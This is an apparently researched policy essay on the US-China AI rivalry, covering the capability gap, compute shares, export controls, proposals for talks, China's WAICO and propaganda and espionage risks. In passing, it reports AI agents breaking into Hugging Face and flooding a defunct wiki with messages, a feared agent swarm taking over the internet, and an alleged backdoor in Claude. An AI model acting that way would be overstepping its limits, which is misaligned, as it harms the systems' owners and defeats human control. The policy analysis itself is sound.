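Several of these figures measure different things. Epoch AI's four-month figure compares models anyone can download with models their owners keep private, whatever country they come from, so it doesn't measure China's lag. UK AISI found a gap of four months on short tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. McGuire's eight months matches CAISI's result, so it may not be an independent estimate.

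The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated, because companies release models only every few months. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 on some scale in September. The best American model scored 148 in January, and a better one scored 155 in May. China is four months behind if the gap is measured from the May release and eight months behind if it is measured from the January one. A straight line between the two American scores passes 150 in early February, which makes the gap about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare fitted lines like this, and CAISI also fits trend lines.

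A performance gap expressed as a percentage is even harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That gap could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

The best estimate of the overall American lead in mid-2026 is six to eight months, since it rests on broad testing that includes unpublished questions. It may be too low, because CAISI compared only publicly available models and American companies were withholding some of their best ones. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed. But there is little sign that China is about to catch up overall, or that the controls have so far produced a long lead.

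Mallaby thinks a lead of three or six months hardly matters, because a country gains more from putting AI to use quickly in its economy and armed forces. McGuire replies that being six months behind becomes a bigger disadvantage as progress speeds up. He adds that a country 18 to 24 months behind could not make up for the gap by putting AI to use faster.

### How much compute each country has

The gap in compute is much larger. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* estimates from Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters that the United States has 77.6% of the world's capacity and China has 10.8%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for shares of 75% and 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electricity consumption. Five American companies owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch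 AI could track at the end of 2025.

McGuire says China will produce only about 2% of the AI computing power of American firms this year. His figure is far lower than the other estimates but compatible with them, because it counts only what China makes itself, while they include the foreign chips it has bought.

None of these figures measures how much computing power Chinese laboratories can use. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Thailand, those chips count toward Thailand's share by location and the United States' share by ownership. So the share available to Chinese laboratories is probably higher than the figures indicate.

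By a rough calculation, such a big gap in chips can produce a lag of only months. Suppose better methods make each chip four times as productive every year, as Amodei guessed, and both countries also triple their stock of chips every year. Each country's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A country with one fifth of its rival's compute reaches the rival's present level in about eight months, and a country with one seventh takes about nine. If China had only the chips it makes itself, and these came to 2% of the American total, the lag would be about 19 months.

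The tripling is only an assumption, and the calculation ignores copying. But it suggests that the arithmetic supports the 18 to 24 month lead McGuire hopes for, if the controls confine China to its own chips. That would take years, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have. Washington is also still approving sales. A House committee said the government had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months, according to a 19 November Reuters report listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Approved chips don't always arrive, as the H200s showed, but Amodei's argument was about keeping China from getting millions of chips.

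### Who changed their mind

Mallaby is the clearest case of someone who publicly changed his mind. In January 2023 he wrote a long essay in the Washington Post supporting the chip controls, which he expected to give America a big lead. He says his doubts began with DeepSeek in early 2025 and grew during an eight-day trip to China in 2026, when people he met kept bringing up AI safety unprompted. Mythos then convinced him that Washington had to try for an agreement, though he still wouldn't give up the controls without getting something in return. He admits that his roughly 30 conversations were not a survey, and his Chinese translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted anything but faster progress.

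Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China, now accepts that a treaty may be necessary, though he still doesn't trust Beijing. In July 2026 he said that a treaty with China "is going to have to be on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. His reason, which has little to do with DeepSeek, is that nobody knows how to stop people from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, so he thinks the United States should test powerful models for longer before releasing them. It can accept the delay only if China doesn't use the time to get ahead. Harris thinks the United States could ensure that either through a treaty that both sides can enforce and verify or by disrupting China's AI industry by means just short of open war.

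Most other people saw the Chinese releases as a new reason for what they already believed. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 appeared. According to Fudan University, his company was still warning in May 2026 that loopholes and distillation could shrink the American lead to a few months. McGuire, who worked on the original controls, said DeepSeek hadn't surprised him. Sacks did revise his estimate of the lead, but he blamed the narrow gap on Biden-era export rules. The Trump administration's move towards talks followed Mythos, an American model.

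The releases changed so few minds partly because supporters of export controls and supporters of talks can each interpret almost any result as support for their position. Supporters of controls can say that the controls work if China falls behind, or that the loopholes need closing if it keeps up. Supporters of talks can say that a close rival is too dangerous to ignore, or that a distant one is safe to talk to.

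The November 2026 rule on rented chips could provide a better test. If it holds and Chinese models fall more than a year behind by the end of 2027, Mallaby will have been wrong to think the controls achieve so little. If the gap is still six to eight months, McGuire will need an explanation other than loopholes. But neither result will prove much if the United States meanwhile ships China hundreds of thousands of chips.

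## Talks combined with pressure through export controls

Chris McGuire wants export controls that go much further than the November chip rule, but he does not want Washington to stop talking to China. McGuire, who worked on Russian arms control at the State Department before he led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks talks will achieve little without tighter controls. Several people in this debate share this view, including, to some extent, Bessent, but McGuire has developed it most fully.

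### How pressure is supposed to produce an agreement

McGuire thinks the Chinese government worries less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States, so it treats safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the talks in Geneva, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls. He also points to Beijing's attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

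He concludes that China won't accept real limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up, and at eight months behind it does believe that. Even if Beijing signed an agreement, Washington could not verify it, and Beijing would not fear punishment for breaking it. McGuire sees three ways to change this:

1. Washington could loosen the chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps its promises.
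2. Washington could tighten the controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing prefers a deal.
3. Washington could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating.

McGuire rejects the first option because it relies on Beijing's goodwill and the third because it relies on a disaster. He thinks the second could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Meanwhile, officials would discuss only safety, not chip controls. He expects these talks to build relationships and prepare for serious negotiations later, but not to change Beijing's mind.

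China would also get something in those later negotiations. McGuire thinks that if the Chinese government were far behind and afraid of what American AI could do to it, it would consider even modest limits on American AI worth bargaining for. It would then keep its word because Washington, with better models, could catch it cheating and punish it.

McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable, and a 24-month lead means models 64 times as capable. Nobody can measure capability precisely enough to take the 64 literally, but the difference explains why he calls the longer lead "an eternity in AI development".

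A problem with the plan is that the gap would take years to widen. If it took two years, then by the same figure American models would be 64 times as capable as they are now by the time serious negotiations began. Until then, the only protection against a shared accident would be a dialogue that McGuire expects to achieve little.

The plan also requires Washington to accept limits on its own AI when it is furthest ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". A president who believes this has less reason to hold back as the US lead grows, and Beijing can work that out. McGuire explains why China would keep such a bargain much more fully than he explains why the United States would, and this seems to be the weakest part of his argument.

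### Beall's floor and Amodei's slowdown

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a former Pentagon official, offered a simpler version in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall on the first day of the Beijing summit. He wants a "competition floor", above which the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint on chips, models, market share and standards. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on the few risks that cross borders, which he identifies as weaponised AI and runaway AI. He asked the two presidents for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and a named official on each side with the power to act on it.

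Beall's evidence comes from conversations in China with Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They knew American policy in detail, including who sponsored individual bills. They complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power, then about blacklisted companies. After that they asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. Beall took this as a sign that American pressure was working. The conversations do suggest that the controls hurt, but people who mainly wanted the controls lifted would also ask to stop talking about competition, so the evidence fits McGuire's suspicions about Chinese motives just as well.

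Beall also says the Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". This is hard to accept, because Washington had imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and many Americans still thought China was years behind when the talks took place in May 2024. If a long lead gives leverage, Geneva should have gone better than the talks of 2026. Beall could reasonably reply that leverage comes from fear, and that no American model in 2024 was as frightening as Mythos, but that would make the length of the lead less important.

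Dario Amodei wants the lead for another purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The other was his fear, after the Hugging Face intrusion, that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

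Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how to control them.

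He combined this with a hard line on China. He urged Washington to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, and wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese state media called the essay a plan to contain China.

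McGuire sees the lead as a way to make China negotiate, while Amodei thinks it also allows American companies to be careful. If those companies alone took an extra year to reach some dangerous level of ability, a rival eight months behind and moving at its old speed would get there four months before them. With a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months, the American companies would still arrive first, by six months to a year. This is a good argument for tighter controls because it holds however Beijing reacts to pressure. But a two-year slowdown would use up even the longest lead McGuire hopes for, so Amodei would need China to slow down too.

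Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories that would lose access to chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the American task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power. An incident channel would be easy to combine with those restrictions because it doesn't require advanced chips. A slowdown would be much harder, since Amodei would be asking China to slow down while it is behind and to accept staying behind.

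In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) conclude that Beijing will never agree to that. They propose that Washington threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a slowdown that binds both countries. This pressure works differently from McGuire's. A threat gives the other side a reason to agree only if agreeing ends the threat, and McGuire would keep chip controls out of the talks, so Beijing could not get them lifted by cooperating. His controls are meant to worsen China's position until a deal looks attractive, which is slower and offers Chinese officials no concessions in the meantime.

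### Whether a weaker rival bargains or refuses

McGuire's plan depends on the claim that Beijing will negotiate seriously once catching up looks hopeless. Some evidence supports the opposite. China has long resisted talks with the United States in areas where it thinks it is behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. It has refused to join nuclear arms talks partly because its arsenal is much smaller than America's. And in September an adviser to the Chinese government said Beijing might no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories had released several impressive models since April. If McGuire's theory were right, those models should have made China harder to deal with, since they gave it more hope of catching up.

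This evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one unnamed adviser describing something that might happen. In November, Daniel Remler still expected Chinese officials to "certainly" bring up the chip controls. The adviser was also talking about China's conditions for holding talks, while McGuire's prediction is about what China would concede in them. A government may find it easier to join talks as an equal and still refuse to concede anything.

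McGuire's own evidence supports a stronger objection to his argument. If Chinese strategists believe the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to a stronger rival, weakening China should make them more wary of concessions. Beall heard the same view in Beijing. When he remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

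The Cold War offers some evidence for each theory. The Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, while it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. It did not accept a cap on long-range missiles until 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

The November rule is a more recent test. Washington announced it on 16 November. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but it also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. On 18 November, Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. In its account of their meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans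 On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing was warm because it badly needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so.

If she is right, pressure made Xi friendlier. But Beijing gave up nothing by offering a hug and a general promise, and the Chinese account omits the one specific result, on military decisions. The episode is therefore hardly any evidence that tightening controls wins concessions, though it is fairly good evidence that Washington can tighten them without ending the talks.

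Washington also cannot choose the level of pressure alone. Beijing can again restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. This helps explain why the administration has adopted only part of McGuire's plan. The Treasury leads the AI talks and helped write the new chip rule, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China can therefore still buy the H200 under licence, one of the loopholes McGuire wants closed.

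### Trading chips for safety

Washington could also ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures, a trade Singer calls "chips for safety". Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI at all. That would be a worse bargain for Washington than the one Singer describes, because it would secure only talks, not commitments to safety measures.

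Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable. He gives little argument for either judgement, but one is easy to find. McGuire objects that the United States would help China catch up and then have to trust it. The exchange would also be uneven, because chips keep working for years after delivery, while a government can drop a safety promise at any time, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

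Rented computing power would be easier to take back, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer. Washington could in principle let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad for a few months at a time, renewing permission only if they met agreed safety standards. This would partly answer the objection, although China would keep any model trained in the meantime, and someone would still have to check that the companies met the standards. The November rule arguably makes such an offer more valuable, since Washington can now restore access it has just restricted. But American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation.

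Offering China less advanced chips would probably get the United States very little in return. Washington has already allowed sales of the H200 without a safety agreement, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies while China builds up its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Beijing would presumably concede more for Nvidia's best processors, but those are the chips that supporters of controls are least willing to sell.

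McGuire wants a dialogue "exclusively focused on safety", but it may be difficult to keep chips out of the talks. Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI safety in the same consultations as tariffs, so either side can easily link the subjects.

### New restrictions just before a meeting

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that pressure just before talks damages them. Shortly before the September session, she argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the main obstacles were political, not technical. Experts already discuss most of the subjects in unofficial meetings, she wrote, but official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. She therefore asked for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

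Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for calling for substantive talks without having published an agenda. She fears a cycle of retaliation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese security database also listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

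On 8 September, five days after her article appeared, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. The talks went ahead, and the two leaders agreed on an incident channel. American officials had also hoped for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai thought agreement on such a group unlikely, and Hindustan Times reports that hopes began to fade with the accusations. Pressure may therefore have limited what the talks achieved without stopping them. Officials had already delayed the session several times before the accusations, so the accusations were not the only problem.

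Xiao would keep the controls and asks only for better timing. Whatever she intends, granting her request would create the engagement trap that Harding and Smith describe. Trump and Xi scheduled four meetings in 2026, so a ban on new restrictions in the month before each one would have covered about a third of the year, and Beijing could extend the ban by proposing more meetings.

People who favour pressure can also do damage through their choice of words. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about export controls. But he cites research showing that people become less willing to cooperate against a common threat when they hear an adversary described in hostile terms. Washington could avoid such language without loosening its export controls.

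### Evidence that would separate the two theories

McGuire's theory is that Beijing makes concessions when it has lost hope of catching up, while the rival theory is that it does so when it feels like an equal. The events of 2026 fit both theories. Before Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September, Anthropic had announced Mythos, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mythos may have scared China into talking, as McGuire's theory suggests, or Kimi K3 may have given it the confidence to talk, as his critics could argue. The Hugging Face accident may have mattered more than either. Jiang told Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis", which is close to McGuire's third option.

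The next two years could be more informative if the gap clearly moves in one direction. If the November rule holds and Chinese models fall eighteen months behind, McGuire's theory predicts that Beijing will stop asking about chips and start discussing limits on its own models. The rival theory predicts that it will demand chips more insistently or stay away. If the gap shrinks instead, the predictions reverse.

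McGuire would need to say in advance how wide a gap is enough. Otherwise he could blame every Chinese refusal on too little pressure, just as supporters of the rival theory could say that China does not yet feel equal enough. Eighteen months, the lower end of his estimate, would be a fair threshold.

Beijing has agreed to meetings both when the gap between American and Chinese models was wide and when it was narrow, so another meeting would not show whether the gap affects its willingness to cooperate. Much better evidence would be a concession that requires a real sacrifice, such as a Chinese laboratory withholding a powerful open-weight model at its government's request and letting foreign experts see the test results behind the decision. If that happened while Chinese models were only six months behind, McGuire's central premise would be wrong.

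## Whether talks hand Beijing a propaganda victory

Some opponents think Washington loses by attending talks even if it keeps up the pressure and concedes nothing. They argue that the talks themselves raise the Chinese government's standing, whatever the two sides agree.

People often confuse the propaganda objection with two others. One is that Beijing is insincere about AI risk, but talks would give even a sincere government the same publicity. The other is that Beijing gains something material. In September, the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. If hopes for a good summit caused that delay, Beijing gained much more than prestige, and opponents should count that gain separately.

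### Who might be impressed

Developing countries are deciding whose AI models to use and whose organisations to join. If the United States treats China as the only other country worth consulting about AI dangers, a Kenyan minister has more reason to take Chinese advice seriously. The same minister might also resent two big powers deciding between themselves how to handle those dangers.

American allies would care more about what the talks imply about Washington's plans. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, partly at American request and at some cost to their own companies. If they suspected that Washington was seeking a separate deal, they would have less reason to keep the restrictions.

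The Chinese public sees an American president treat Xi as an equal, which supports the Communist Party's claim to have restored China's international standing. American voters might decide that a government willing to discuss AI safety is less of a threat than they thought, which could weaken support for export controls. All four mechanisms are plausible, and they could operate even if the talks achieve nothing.

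### The charge in print

The harshest published criticism is of the 2026 summits as a whole, so opponents of the AI dialogue have to argue that it applies there too. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan says Trump "elevated Xi's international stature to unprecedented heights". Kuo Yu-jen, another Taiwanese academic, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the meetings served Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". In the same article, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that strategically the United States has "gained nothing".

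Only Chen's objection is purely that talks give Beijing prestige. Kuo complains about lost time, and Wang about Taiwan and an "easing of the technology embargo", though Washington tightened its chip rules in the week Wang was describing.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* applies the charge to AI. Before the September summit, it compared what each side reportedly wanted. Washington wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted looser chip controls, and only one of these was "the shopping list of a side that thinks it is winning". On this view, Washington signals weakness just by asking for talks. But a country that asks for chips is admitting that it lacks them, so the two requests are weak evidence of who is ahead.

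### What China has built without Washington

China's diplomatic campaign on AI began before the official talks. In October 2023, a month before he met Biden at Woodside, Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles: each country should have sovereignty over how it uses AI, and AI should be a global public good under the United Nations.

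In July 2025, China published an action plan on global AI governance at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards.

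| Region | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
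| Europe (with Georgia) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the members have nearly half of the world's population. Based on recent population figures, the share is closer to 40%, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. No NATO country is on the list, and neither is India, Japan or South Korea.

So far WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator. Its priorities include training people and matching countries that need AI tools with suppliers. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came to Shanghai and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first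 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

This is awkward for Beijing once it starts talking to Washington, because two countries are an even smaller group. Chinese officials therefore describe the dialogue as serving the rest of the world. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all", Yeni Şafak reported. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

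Wang was speaking to John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's trustees, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua reported that both Americans had offered congratulations on Xi's successful visit to the United States. Neither man represented the American government, so Beijing can get this sort of publicity from unofficial meetings too.

### What each government advertised

After the September summit, both governments announced the same AI dialogue and incident channel but promoted them to different audiences. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) opens with "Delivering for Americans" and announces Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. Wang Yi said the visit would have "a far-reaching impact on world peace and development", according to Mint's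 *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump faced congressional elections in less than six weeks, while Wang's statement better suited an audience that wanted to see China as a great power.

The two governments differed openly on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reported. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Asked about this by a reporter, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone should keep discussing the matter as the technology develops, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The ministry did not confirm that Xi liked the term or had agreed to use it, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence".

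Trump claimed again on 20 November that Xi liked the name, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). So Washington, not Beijing, claimed a symbolic victory in this dispute. Washington could not document its claim, and Beijing politely did not correct it, apparently because Chinese officials cared more about keeping Trump friendly.

Beijing did better in November, when it published its official summary of the Shenzhen meeting before the White House released one. The Chinese summary covered AI safety, Taiwan and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* points out that the summary left out the trade truce, Chinese farm purchases, rare earths, chip controls and two Americans detained in China. American officials promoted their results on television instead,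 where Bessent ranked the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements.

For at least a day or two, Beijing's was the only official text available. This gave Beijing a publicity advantage, but Washington could have prevented it by publishing its own summary promptly.

Chinese state media also made good use of Trump's compliments. Global Times quoted him telling Fox News that his airport welcome showed "great respect", and reported that he called Shenzhen "immaculate" and complained about dirty roads and potholes in American cities (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). But it also reported that he ranked China second to the United States in AI.

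None of this praise came from the AI talks. When officials held their first AI session in September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry mentioned it in one sentence at a press conference about trade. Global Times put that sentence in its headline but had no pictures of the session.

### Whether Beijing gains more if Washington stays away

Whether talks hand Beijing a propaganda victory depends on how much more it gains with them than without them. The closest thing to a test is the period from January 2025 to spring 2026, when the official AI talks had lapsed. Li Qiang proposed the new organisation during that period, and there is no obvious sign that American absence slowed him down.

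Attendance at the Shanghai conference also grew. The 2025 event attracted representatives from more than 40 countries and international organisations, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later the number was 102, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The 2026 conference took place two months after Trump and Xi agreed to start talks, so American recognition may have helped a little. But countries could also sign up to WAICO at that conference, which seems a better explanation.

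If Washington refused even to discuss AI accidents, Beijing could make itself look responsible simply by offering to, because American companies caused the best-known accidents of 2026. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, makes this point about the Hugging Face intrusion and an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents posted roughly 18,000 messages on a defunct German wiki.

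Washington also can't avoid Chinese publicity by working only with its friends, because Beijing can present itself as the champion of the excluded when it is left out, just as it can present itself as a great power when it is included. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

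American participation in talks probably helps Beijing most with the Chinese public, for whom equal treatment by Washington is what matters. If the United States stays away, Beijing probably gains most in developing countries, where its main argument is that rich countries want to keep AI for themselves. The effect on American allies could favor either country, depending largely on whether Washington consults them first.

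These are guesses, because the available evidence is about publicity rather than opinion. The Shanghai organisers claim more than 3 billion online views for their 2026 conference, but that figure doesn't show what viewers thought of China. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, and the Brazilian magazine Veja contrasted Xi's call for cooperation to keep AI under human control with Trump's attack on "globalist regulation". Some readers may have thought better of Xi as a result, but Trump could have made that attack even if the two governments had never discussed AI.

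None of this evidence isolates the effect of talks on foreign opinion. Pollsters might be able to isolate it by asking comparable groups the same questions about China just before and just after an AI session, preferably one not held alongside a summit.

### Whether prestige is a cheap price

Advocates can concede that Beijing gains some prestige and reply that this does the United States little harm. Prestige does not help China train AI models, and Washington benefits if the talks yield the insight into Chinese AI that the former officials in Chow's report expect. Prestige might even restrain Beijing a little, because Xi has told the world that AI must always remain under human control and would look bad if his officials ignored a call about a runaway agent. But fear of looking bad did not make the Chinese military answer the phone during the balloon incident.

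Opponents reasonably reply that prestige accumulates. The phrase "strategic stability" is an example. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House described a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing described the start of a multiyear framework of "strategic stability", according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima (2026). By September the White House was using the phrase in its own fact sheet, as The Korea Times reported, and in November China announced that the two countries would draw up an action plan for it. Each step looked harmless, but Beijing now has a jointly endorsed description of the relationship that it can cite against the next American restriction. Its commerce ministry has already complained that the November chip rule broke understandings between the two leaders.

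Prestige could also help WAICO attract members. If those members adopt Chinese technical standards, American companies could lose customers and Bessent would find it harder to spread American practices. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to Chinese-led standards.

The rejoinder is right that propaganda gains accumulate, but that is mostly an argument against summits. "Strategic stability" describes the whole relationship, and Trump and Xi would have met to discuss tariffs and rare earths even if AI had never come up. A meeting of engineers adds very little to what Beijing gains from a summit.

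American officials make the talks more useful to Beijing as propaganda by the way they describe them. In May, Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In November he said the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, Sputnik reported. If Beijing wants prestige from the dialogue, Bessent was giving it to them before Chinese officials had done anything to earn it. A dull joint statement from the two countries' testing agencies would give state media much less material for propaganda.

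## What could leak through talks, and what could be learned

Everyone can see a government enjoying its prestige. Opponents also worry about what Beijing might take home from a meeting unnoticed, as Senator Blumenthal did when he predicted intellectual property theft. People use the word "leakage" for at least four different problems:

- Intelligence officers might attend as delegates or scholars and collect what they hear.
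- American experts might explain a safety method that also makes models more capable.
- Either side might reveal its own weak points, or how far its models have advanced.
- A foreign intelligence service might use personal contact to recruit participants or influence their views.

Each problem needs its own precautions. A strict agenda can keep sensitive methods out of the discussion, for example, but it doesn't prevent a delegate from contacting an American engineer outside the meetings.

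### Spies, scholars and recruiters

Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that American officials allege China sends spies to Track II meetings. The article gives the allegation one sentence and names no official, spy or meeting. The allegation is plausible, since any intelligence service would be interested in such meetings, but it doesn't show how often this happens or what anyone has learned.

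Better evidence links one Chinese think tank, CICIR, to the intelligence services. American specialists have long described the Beijing institute, which cited Mythos on the eve of the May summit, as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In a 2011 profile, the US government's Open Source Center described it as affiliated with the ministry. These descriptions are weak evidence about what any particular CICIR scholar does at a meeting, but a sensible American participant would assume the ministry can read the scholar's notes.

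That could even be useful, because if American AI agents broke into a hospital in Chengdu, the ministry would probably help decide whether the intrusion was an American operation. Its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, according to Hindustan Times. He is one of the people Washington would most need to convince that the intrusion was an accident.

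The best documented attempt to get access to American AI through an unofficial meeting was an open request. In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment brought American and Chinese experts together in Singapore. Outside the formal sessions, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give China access to the company's Mythos model, and they refused, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials said the Chinese government had almost certainly approved it.

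The account gives the place, the month and the host, but it relies on unnamed people who had heard about the conversations. Anthropic would not discuss the request, and a Chinese embassy spokesman said he wasn't familiar with it. Semafor and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), both credit the New York Times, so they don't independently confirm the account. The published accounts don't name the think tank, and there is no good reason to assume it was CICIR.

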